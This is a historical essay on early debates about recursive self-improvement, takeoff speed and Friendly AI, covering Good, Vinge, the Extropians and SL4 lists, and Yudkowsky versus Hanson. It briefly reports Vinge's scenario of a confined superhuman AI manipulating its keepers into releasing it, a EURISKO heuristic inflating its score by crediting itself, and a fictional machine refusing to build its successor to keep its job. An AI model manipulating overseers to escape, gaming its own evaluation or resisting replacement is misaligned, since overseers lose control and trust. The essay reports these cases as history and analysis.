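# Early debates on recursive self-improvement and Friendly AI, 1993 to 2004

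## The people, the mailing lists and the ideas they started from

Recursive self-improvement is when an artificial intelligence (AI) improves its own ability to think, including its ability to make further improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, gave the name Friendly AI to an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay so as it changes itself. Between about 1993 and 2004, a few hundred people argued over both ideas, mostly by email and mostly outside universities. They debated whether a machine could raise itself to superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. They also argued about how fast that would happen, when it would come, who would build such a machine and what would make it benevolent. Most of the discussion took place on two mailing lists: the Extropians list, which dates from the early 1990s, and SL4, which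 Yudkowsky started in 2000.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The central argument is decades older than the lists. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records in a timeline of such ideas. The version that later writers quote comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits him with the basic argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it:

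1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than any that humans can design, and better than itself.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

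Step 3 is the first part of Good's argument that is open to dispute, since the earlier steps only give a definition and observe that design takes thought. A machine could beat every human engineer and still fail to find a design better than its own. If it did find one, the next improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case progress would slow down instead of exploding. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't estimate how large each gain would be or how long it would take. Much of the later dispute about speed is about the size and timing of these gains.

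The argument also assumes that a first ultraintelligent machine can be built, and Good's case for this was short. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not pay for itself, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He offered no calculation for the factor of two, which matters to his case because it puts the cost of a superhuman machine close to that of a human-level one.

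Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network (a web of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells). It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so teaching it would resemble teaching a child. He touched on self-modification when he recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design its successor because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but a few pages later he allowed that the human race might become redundant. He wrote that the machine's value to the world would be enormous, "although the sign is uncertain".

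### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the event the name that stuck. His own list of his non-fiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, puts his first printed piece on the Singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The text that most shaped the mailing lists came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he saw four ways for it to happen:

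- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. This is the AI route.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge used the steady progress of hardware to forecast that such intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He extended Good's idea of a runaway growth in intelligence, arguing that greater intelligence would speed up all technical progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, while humans can test them in their heads and solve many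 problems thousands of times faster. Entities that ran such simulations much faster again would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. The analogy is a reason to expect a large change, but Vinge had no model of how fast it would happen. He chose the word "singularity" because existing models of the world would have to be discarded once superhuman intelligence existed.

Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone would ever produce the strong kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run very fast, would add up to any human insight.

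Vinge was much gloomier than Good about whether humans could control such machines. A machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and examining what they produced. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour unrestricted models. For the same reason, he thought a legal ban would only ensure that somebody else built such a machine first.

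Vinge had hoped that the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, would be safer as well as easier, since it starts from a mind that already works. He ended up unsure, because amplified individuals might form a sinister elite and because humans have an evolved tendency toward deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

Vinge acknowledged that he could be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the machines of 1993 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work, and runaway self-improvement would never begin. The weakest point in his argument, which he shares with Good, is the claim that superhuman machines would follow human-equivalent ones shortly. He had "little doubt" of this but did not argue for it.

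People soon used the word in ways that departed from his definition. Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, reported that some people on the Extropians list used it to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, while others meant a horizon beyond which earlier people could not understand events.

### The Extropians list

Max More, a British-born philosopher, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute. More recalled in the newsletter Roots of Progress that they were graduate students with no money. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean intelligence, vitality and growth. The email list followed in 1991, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. At first, only paying members could join, and they were not allowed to pass postings on. In May 1998, More announced in *META: Extropians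 list to become two lists* that there would be one list open to anyone and another for institute members tired of debating the basics.

The mailing list was never large. It had 328 subscribers in March 2000, according to the subject line of a thread that the novelist Charlie Stross replied to (*Re: META: 328 subscribers*). *The Politics of Transhumanism* mentions "thousands of subscribers", but that figure also includes a decade of regional and topical lists.

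*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) listed the principles that Extropians shared "to various degrees": boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. In practice, Extropians wanted longer lives, stronger minds and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), and they firmly believed that free markets coordinate people better than experts or states do. The reading list included Ayn Rand and the anarcho-capitalist economist David Friedman. More wrote that only "some of us" expected a Singularity.

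Participants disagreed about how far politics defined the movement. Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, described extropianism as transhumanism (the wider movement to improve humans through technology) plus something like anarcho-capitalism. More objected that the Principles had never required it, and Bostrom apologised. But *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* refers to "the libertarian orientation of most extropians", and that orientation is easy to find in the archive. Most of these people already distrusted governments when they later discussed whether a government should regulate AI.

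### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky liked the Extropians list but wanted something more practical. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called it the parent of a new list where people could ask for help and investment, propose projects and report results. He described the favourite topics on the Extropians list as spectacular technology, impressive feats of reasoning, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy for the remote future.

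SL4 came a year later. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", from Yudkowsky's scale of how advanced a future a person can contemplate calmly. Level 0 is present-day technology, and level 4 is superhuman intelligence. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, from October 2000, Yudkowsky explained that someone at level 2 can think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair", and added that almost everybody used the levels for what fascinated people instead. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later essay, treats level 4 as different from the others because it concerns the consequences of one powerful technology rather than the sum of many. In practice, the name served to filter newcomers, who were supposed to have got over their astonishment already so that the list could go straight to the details.

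In the same year Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, with money from Brian Atkins and his wife Sabine. Atkins was an internet entrepreneur and an Extropian who was on the list by December 1997 (Atkins, 1997, *Re: WIRED 6.01/Technocracy R.I.P.*). The institute was first meant to speed up the arrival of AI. It turned to the dangers later, when Yudkowsky stopped believing that a very intelligent machine would be good by default. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

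### The other regulars

Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI research, was the most persistent critic of the idea that one machine could suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world. His long argument with Yudkowsky was eventually collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Bostrom, a young Swedish philosopher who was later at Oxford, wrote the movement's history in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Finney, a programmer of encryption software, was a careful and usually sceptical participant. Outside these circles, people remember him for receiving the first bitcoin payment. Anders Sandberg, also Swedish, studied computational models of the brain. Eugene Leitl was a chemist by training.

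Two others had built large software systems, which was uncommon on the lists. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, ran a company that was trying to build a general thinking machine. He also wrote *The Extropian Creed*, an essay criticising the Extropians. In it he quotes, with evident discomfort, the roboticist Hans Moravec comparing poor people to failed species. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote software for visualising scientific data and became the main critic of Yudkowsky's design for a Friendly AI.

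### What AI could do at the time

Little in the AI of the 1990s suggested that any of this was near. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess. Expert systems applied if-then rules that engineers had written after interviewing human specialists. They were useful for narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders, but failed when a case fell outside the rules. Neural networks learned from examples, but they were tiny. One of the best known, from 1998, had about 60,000 adjustable weights and read handwritten digits, an ability that banks used to process cheques.

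Even sympathisers were unimpressed. People had been predicting breakthroughs since the 1950s, Finney wrote in November 1996, and progress had been "almost non-existant".

Few academic AI researchers took part in the debates. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of the field, among the notable members, but he was an exception. The field's history probably explains much of this. AI researchers had more than once promised too much and lost funding for it, so they had little to gain professionally from discussing superintelligence, especially on a list that also discussed freezing the dead. Disbelief in thinking machines was only part of the reason. Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, generally agreed that minds could exist without biology, and that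 most of them expected hardware as powerful as the brain in ten to forty years. He noted that most controversy in AI concerned whether a machine could equal a human at all. People on the lists assumed it could and argued about what would happen next.

### What survives of the lists

The public archive of the Extropians mailing list starts in July 1996. That August, More (1996) told Leitl in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that there was "no archive for the first five years". Yudkowsky (1999) found out only three years later and, in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More, in his own *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax because he had kept practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992". His copy was private, so for the years just after Vinge's essay, the evidence is mostly essays, magazine articles and what people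 remembered later.

The public record is still large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors searchable, and Wei Dai, a cryptographer and participant at the time, hosts an older index. Hanson's university pages keep a selection from the list's 1998 discussion of Vinge's concept. After technical trouble, the list moved to a new platform as extropy-chat. Its archive begins about a year and a half after Dai's ends, leaving a gap in the early 2000s. Extropy-chat outlived its parent body, the Extropy Institute. In *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*, Natasha Vita-More (2006) told the list's readers that the institute had achieved its goals and served its mission.

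SL4's messages were archived on the list's own website. Former readers were still linking to individual posts long after the discussion had died down, and some said they worried about how long anyone would keep paying for the domain name. At least one backup of the archive exists.

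## What recursive self-improvement meant

Good and Vinge wrote about machines that design better machines. On the mailing lists, this became a machine that redesigns itself. People had hoped for self-improving software long before then. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed it as a milestone that would come five to ten years after a general theory of problem solving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces the hope to the beginnings of computer science. Between 1996 and 2002, Yudkowsky added an account of the feedback such a program would set off and what could stop it.

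### A program that works on itself

A chess program that learns from its own games improves itself, but not recursively, because getting better at chess does not help it rewrite its learning method.

An optimising compiler translates code that people write into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. Programmers can run one on its own source code to get a faster compiler, but the new compiler uses the same techniques as the old one, so another pass finds nothing new. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, put optimising compilers at the bottom of his scale because none of the many improvements they may make is an improvement in design.

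Faster hardware alone does not qualify either. If engineers move an AI to a chip that runs twice as fast, it reaches the same conclusions in half the time, but the engineers, not the AI, made the improvement. Faster hardware counts as recursive self-improvement only when the AI designs the chips it will run on.

Engineering tools come closer to recursive self-improvement, because chip designers use computers to design the next generation of chips. But people still do the inventing, and the tools don't improve their brains. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's Law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) if Intel's engineers suddenly had much better or much worse computers. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to about seventeen or nineteen, since computing power was not what held the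 engineers back.

Hanson had pointed out that humans have been improving themselves for a long time, and that this history ought to tell us something about how intelligence grows. Yudkowsky replied on the Extropians list on 8 September 1998 that a self-improving AI would have a different structure. Evolution ("B") had optimised humans ("A"). If humans took control of their own genetics, A and B would each be changing the other. He thought even this was far from the case of an AI, where "C" optimises "C". He argued that no creature in nature does this, so nobody could predict the course of such a process from the history of genes or economies.

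That gives a reason to distrust the analogies but offers little to replace them. When Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's own estimates rested on, if not on analogy, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He had not built it, so his estimates depended on the quality of the design on paper.

### The shrinking doubling time

The best-known illustration predates that exchange. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled reading a sentence in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* about human history reaching a kind of singularity, and immediately deciding how he would spend his life. A few months later he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity*, told the list that the essay was an attempt to "forcibly drive home" how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be.

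The essay starts from the observation that human researchers double computing speed every two years. If AIs equal to humans then took over the research, and ran on the computers they were improving, each doubling would still take them two years of thinking. But after the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the second would take only one calendar year. A 2005 blog post, *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces the key lines.

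| Doubling | Speed of the AI researchers | Calendar time needed | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × human | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 2 × human | 1 year | 3 years |
| Third | 4 × human | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| Fourth | 8 × human | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| Fifth | 16 × human | 1.5 months | 3.875 years |

The intervals form an infinite geometric series, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which sums to 4. Taken literally, the series implies that the AIs become infinitely fast four years after they reach human equivalence.

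The argument for acceleration depends on reading the two years as years of work. In a selection of the September 1998 posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson read them as calendar years. He argued that if computers come to dominate the economy and keep growing at their present rate, the result is a doubling about every two years, with no acceleration.

The series also holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes twice as much as the one before, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel, and doublings still arrive every two years. If the amount triples each time, the intervals lengthen from two years to three, then to four and a half. Some of the work is also physical, such as building a chip factory, which takes time however fast its designers think.

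Hanson quoted the passage during the 1998 debate. Yudkowsky replied on 18 September that he had written it to introduce explosive growth and positive feedback, not as a technical argument, and that the scenario was not plausible. He said that nothing justified assuming that the doubling time, which he now gave as eighteen months, would continue for ever, or that AIs would have exactly human abilities and need exactly the human doubling time. He added that the passage left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed.

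His first reason counts against the conclusion as well as the scenario. He cared most about the omissions, which led him to expect a more abrupt course than the example described, and he called the example a "pessimistic projection". He still thought it showed that once AIs affect the rate of progress, that rate depends on how much progress has already been made, and the human record is no longer a guide.

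The AIs in the example think the same kind of thoughts faster without becoming more intelligent, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. The feedback depends entirely on faster hardware, which somebody has to manufacture. Yudkowsky's later work was about feedback in which the AI rewrites its own program.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

An objection from Max More prompted Yudkowsky to write *Coding A Transhuman AI*. More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that drastic superintelligence would follow immediately. Yudkowsky considered this the best objection anyone had raised. He began listing every property of a self-improving AI that would affect the answer, then realised he was writing a separate document. He announced it on 7 September 1998 as "about halfway complete at 210K" (210 kilobytes) in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky,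 1998).

*Coding a Transhuman AI* describes what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, one that starts out modest and grows by understanding and rewriting itself. Yudkowsky told Hanson on 11 September that nobody could challenge or support the idea without a specific architecture, and that the alternative was "battling analogies". Yudkowsky (2000) presented the second version, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", and the Singularity Institute issued a further version in 2001 as *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. By then, according to a note in *The Plan to Singularity*, he thought a better understanding of seed AI might allow a project to build one with fewer resources than he had expected. Yudkowsky (2001) discussed what goals such an AI should have in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

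The model of how a seed AI would grow is in a companion page. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, relates three quantities:

- **Power** is the computing hardware available. In the short run it is fixed, or at least has a ceiling, even if the ceiling is the whole internet.
- **Efficiency** is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power.
- **Intelligence** follows from the other two. More of it allows the AI to optimise its own code better, which raises efficiency.

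A gain in intelligence produces a gain in efficiency, which produces another gain in intelligence. What happens next depends on how large the second gain is relative to the first. Yudkowsky expressed this as a slope, the change in efficiency for each change in intelligence. He gave no numbers, but the logic is that of another geometric series. Call the ratio of each gain to the one before it *r*. Suppose that programmers raise the AI's intelligence by 10 units and *r* is 0.5. The AI then adds 5 units by itself, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total approaches 20. In general, an initial gain *g* leads to a total gain of *g*/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below one. If *r* is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and they keep growing.

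Yudkowsky said an AI has hit a bottleneck when its gains from self-improvement die out. He used "Transcend Point" for the point where each gain becomes large enough to keep the process going. He placed a "Singularity Point" beyond that, where the AI is intelligent enough to design better hardware too, so its computing power is no longer fixed and becomes part of the self-improvement loop.

This is why he expected growth to come in jumps. In his view, an AI just below the threshold barely improves without help from programmers or new hardware, while one just above it improves rapidly. Long, steady growth would therefore require *r* to stay close to one throughout. He granted that on a slow enough computer, people might see the "snap" happen gradually.

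The argument is good on the shape of the curve but weak on its speed, because the model doesn't specify how long each round of improvement takes. If each round takes five years, even an *r* above one gives a gradual rise. The model also treats intelligence as a single number and assumes that *r*, once above one, stays there long enough to matter, which is still an open question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a recent analysis, frames that question in terms that researchers can try to measure, namely whether the returns to software research are greater than one, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles what the software can do.

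Yudkowsky cited history as evidence that such thresholds exist. He saw human evolution as long stability followed by sudden leaps, such as the appearance of the Cro-Magnons, and he described AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". This argument is hard to reconcile with his warning, in the same post, against reasoning by analogy. He could fairly say that he was only answering Hanson, who had cited experience as evidence of slow accumulation.

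He worked through two cases of how hardware affects an AI's growth. In the first, human programmers are clumsier than the process that wires the brain, and the earliest seed AI needs a hundred times the brain's computing power just to be crude and barely conscious. Once it learns to match the brain's efficiency, it can run its old intelligence on 1 per cent of its hardware and use the other 99 per cent for further growth, so a less efficient start leads to a bigger jump. In the second case, the programmers do better than nature, and the AI reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power. It has no spare capacity and may be no more efficient than its creators could make it, so it could stay at the human level through two or three more doublings of hardware. He thought such a plateau could last ten years at most, but did not show where the figure came from.

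Yudkowsky acknowledged that More's doubt still applied in this second case. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might indicate a universal bottleneck. He replied that genes and a low-level biological process wire the brain, and neither gets smarter when the brain does, so the human level is where a process without self-improvement happened to stop. He posted the main passages to the list as *Human AI to superhuman* (1998).

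### What the AI would have to understand

Yudkowsky thought the decisive bottleneck was architecture, his term for the overall plan by which a program's parts work together. An AI that doesn't understand its own architecture can speed up its existing routines, including the ones that do the speeding up, while an AI that understands it can write new abilities for itself or write a better AI. He therefore guessed that architecture was the Transcend Point, and that an AI would reach it before human-level intelligence. He also claimed, with "no great force", that no further bottleneck would follow.

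Yudkowsky wanted the AI to understand code directly, through a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive the structure of a program as immediately as people perceive shapes. Human programmers have no such sense, so they work out what a program does line by line, as someone without a visual cortex would have to reason about the rotation of a solid object. He modeled the idea on David Marr's account of vision as a series of steps from a flat image to a three-dimensional scene, with an intermediate stage that Marr called the 2½-D sketch. In a June 1999 thread about the seed AI concept, Yudkowsky wrote that "what we need is not 2.5D vision; we need 2.5D code", meaning the layers between raw instructions and their purpose.

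He expected a second advantage from combining deliberate thought with fast routine computation. He imagined a Kasparov with Deep Blue built in, who could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while the machine searched a million moves, and continue thinking with the answer. He argued that an AI with the same combination of abilities in programming would far surpass humans at the one skill the loop depends on.

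The argument is conditional on somebody building a sense for code, and *Coding a Transhuman AI* was a plan for a program that did not exist. Vision is also an awkward model, because Marr could check his stages against what eyes and brains do, but nothing in nature perceives software.

### EURISKO

The one working precedent came from Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist. He first wrote AM, a program that started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. A typical heuristic might be to look for a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. By applying these rules, AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. Its discoveries then dwindled because its heuristics were suited to sets and it could not write new ones for number theory.

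Lenat designed EURISKO, which followed around 1980, to remove that limit. He stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, broken into small labelled parts: when to apply it, what to do, what it had led to so far, and how much it was worth. The program then ran in a cycle:

1. Take the most promising task from a list.
2. Apply the heuristics whose conditions fit the task.
3. Record the results and adjust the worth of the heuristics that produced them.
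4. Sometimes make a heuristic itself the task: generalise it, narrow it or alter one of its parts, and try out the new version.

Since heuristics and concepts had the same form, a heuristic for improving concepts could also improve heuristics, including itself. In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to enter a tournament of the war game *Traveller*, in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget under a long set of rules. After many simulated battles, the program settled on a large swarm of small, slow, heavily armed ships, which won the tournament. Another EURISKO fleet won the next year under changed rules. Lenat had regularly reviewed the program's output and discarded the bad ideas, and he credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first victory.

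One of EURISKO's heuristics also gained a high score without making the program better at anything. It added its own name to the recorded discoverers of other heuristics that had proved valuable.

According to Yudkowsky, EURISKO lacked the ability to program new domains. For each new field, such as fleet or circuit design, Lenat had to supply the starting concepts and the test for evaluating the program's ideas. Within those limits the heuristics improved for a while, and then the gains faded. In the terms of the 1998 model, *r* was below one. EURISKO used its heuristics to improve its heuristics, but the code that ran them and the domains they worked in stayed as Lenat had written them. Lenat concluded that the program had too little knowledge of the world and moved on to Cyc, a vast hand-built store of common-sense knowledge.

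Yudkowsky took all this as evidence of a bottleneck at architecture. EURISKO is fair evidence that a self-modifying program gets stuck there, but it doesn't show what a program would do once past it. By 2002 he had also become more guarded about EURISKO, describing its results as controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. He was puzzled that hardly anyone, not even Lenat, had reused self-modifying heuristics. He guessed that this was because the code was not open and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

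### The 2002 version

Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization* for an academic anthology that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. Most of it is a theory of general intelligence, which he describes as many specialised parts working together on five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The third part covers seed AI, which he defines as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He rejects the idea that a simple program could bootstrap itself to intelligence. He argues that its builders must give it a good deal of general intelligence before self-improvement becomes useful.

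The paper replaces the letters A, B and C with a better distinction. Any process of improvement has an improver and material that it works on. In weak self-improvement, improvements to the material lead to further improvements, but the improver stays the same. Human culture is an example. Knowledge has grown exponentially because it makes more knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains that acquire it have hardly changed in 50,000 years. In strong self-improvement, the changes also improve the improver. This answers Hanson's point more directly than the 1998 reply did, because the paper accepts that human history contains real feedback and specifies what is missing from it.

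Yudkowsky drew a cautious conclusion. A strongly self-improving AI begins with a very weak improver, so its early growth might be slower than exponential, and its later growth might be faster. While the AI is young, people do nearly all the work. He divided the sharing of that work into four epochs:

1. The AI contributes no more than an optimising compiler does.
2. It can improve a handful of its own components, but this does not noticeably speed up the project.
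3. It takes over a significant part of the work, while progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity.
4. It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time.

He left out the next two epochs, in which the AI equals and then overtakes the programmers, and remarked that AI researchers treated the subject as taboo. The subject is no longer taboo, and *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026, in *Der Spiegel*) reports that researchers are working on self-optimising AI and that companies are raising hundreds of millions for it. The epochs are still a useful check on such projects, because an AI that writes most of a company's code belongs in the third epoch if people supply the ideas.

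Yudkowsky argued that the later epochs are reachable because, if humans can build an AI of human-equivalent intelligence, that AI can surely improve its own source code, a programming problem humans have already solved. This is persuasive up to a point, but an AI equal to one human programmer only adds one member to the team that built it, which is far from self-sustaining feedback. His stronger point was that the AI needn't match people in every ability. Compilers already beat most programmers at low-level optimisation because they are fast and don't get bored, and an AI with a sense for code might have the same advantages at higher levels of design.

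He now compared the process to a row of dominoes. The effect of one improvement depends on how many others it triggers, which depends on how the dominoes are arranged, and nobody had seen the arrangement. He had guessed in 1998 at the threshold where self-improvement becomes open-ended, but in 2002 he wrote that "we have no idea" where it lies or how fast progress would be after that. He remained sure that an AI would not stay at the human level for long, because he thought it would be too great a coincidence for the limits of machine intelligence to fall exactly where evolution had left *Homo sapiens*.

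## Whether the growth would be sudden or gradual

On the mailing lists, a hard takeoff meant that AI would pass from roughly human level to superintelligence within hours to months, and a soft takeoff meant that this would take years to decades. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, while More and Hanson doubted it. Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be "ever so much safer". In a soft takeoff, people can watch the machines improve and correct their mistakes, whereas whoever builds the first machine in a hard takeoff may get no second attempt.

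### The 1998 discussion

Hanson had found that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it, so he asked people to comment only on Vinge's version. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited. Thirteen sent comments, including More, Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson, but Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler did not. Vinge answered each comment, and in September 1998 the discussion moved to the Extropians list for two weeks of open debate. Hanson (1998) told the list in *Singularity discussion has begun* that he would be both editor and participant, and would try to make clear in each post which role he was taking.

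By then Vinge had reduced his position to two claims: people will plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues for another few years, and later progress will be qualitatively harder to understand than past progress. Neither claim specifies how fast that later progress would be. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) called timing the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants could become almost anything in a billion years, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

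Vinge had supported this with his analogy between natural selection and minds that test solutions by simulation. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster within a century without much increase in the rate of progress.

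In posts that Hanson later selected, Finney suggested that there might be a threshold, and that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. He added that growth figures might miss the change, because laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could adopt them. Hanson replied that economies had always had more ideas than they could use.

Vinge never defended a particular speed, and on 16 September Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". As far as Hanson could tell, Vinge's "singularity" just meant that big changes would come with superhumans. That left Yudkowsky, who had a definite model of a seed AI and was willing to argue for explosive growth.

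### Easy improvements first

In his comment on Vinge, Hanson described a scenario he thought many people had in mind, in which an engineer makes itself 1 per cent smarter and then starts again. If the task stays equally hard while the engineer gets better at it, each round takes less time than the last, and intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so later years of schooling add less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but at a steady rate. Engineers with computers were in effect much "smarter" than engineers without them, yet Moore's Law had not accelerated, because their design problems had become harder too.

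Yudkowsky accepted this pattern for the last 50,000 years of human genetic history and rejected it for anything longer. In his post of 8 September, he described progress as "a series of breakthroughs and bottlenecks". Each breakthrough opens up easy gains, and when those run out, progress is slow until the next one. He fully expected a long period in which programmers would add computers to a seed AI and fiddle with its code, followed by a sudden rise once the AI found the right breakthrough.

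Both men believed that easy gains run out. They disagreed about whether an AI would reach the next breakthrough before that happened, and neither could count the gains in advance.

Damien Sullivan, another commenter, pointed out on 18 September that part of the feedback already existed. Programs help to lay out a chip and simulate it before anyone builds it. An engineer uses chip C0 to design the faster C1, which then helps to design C2. Sullivan doubted that anyone could design current chips without their predecessors. This loop had been running for years and had produced exponential growth, with a doubling at regular intervals. He expected computers to take over more of the work, but wrote "I don't see why" the result would be explosive, with the intervals shrinking.

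### How much harder each step gets

A small calculation helps to locate the disagreement. It is an illustration with invented starting values, and nobody on the list put it in this form. Suppose again that AIs do all the research on the computers they run on, and that their first doubling of speed takes two years. Each further doubling needs *r* times as much thinking as the one before, while the AIs think twice as fast each time. Counting from *n* = 0, the *n*-th doubling takes

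2 × (*r*/2)^*n* years.

A high *r* here means slow growth. (In the earlier account of Yudkowsky's 1998 model, *r* was the ratio between successive gains, so a high value meant fast growth.) If *r* is below two, the intervals shrink and add up to 4/(2 − *r*) years.

| *r* | First four doublings, in years | Time to a thousandfold speed-up | Time to infinite speed, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | just under 4 years | 4 years |
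| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | never |

Yudkowsky's essay assumed an *r* of one. His conclusion still holds if each doubling is 50 percent harder than the last, since speed then runs away within eight years. If *r* is two or more, Hanson is right. At 1.9, growth runs away in theory, but a thousandfold speed-up takes sixteen years instead of the twenty it would take at an *r* of two, and people living through it would probably call it gradual. Proving that self-improvement feeds on itself would therefore not settle whether the takeoff is sudden.

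Hanson had some evidence about the size of *r*, although he didn't use the term. He wrote on 18 September that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over half a century but the doubling time had not shortened in proportion, and he asked whether anyone had figures. In a much later analysis of long-run growth, Open Philanthropy also notes that keeping up with Moore's Law is getting more expensive. Both observations suggest that *r* is above one.

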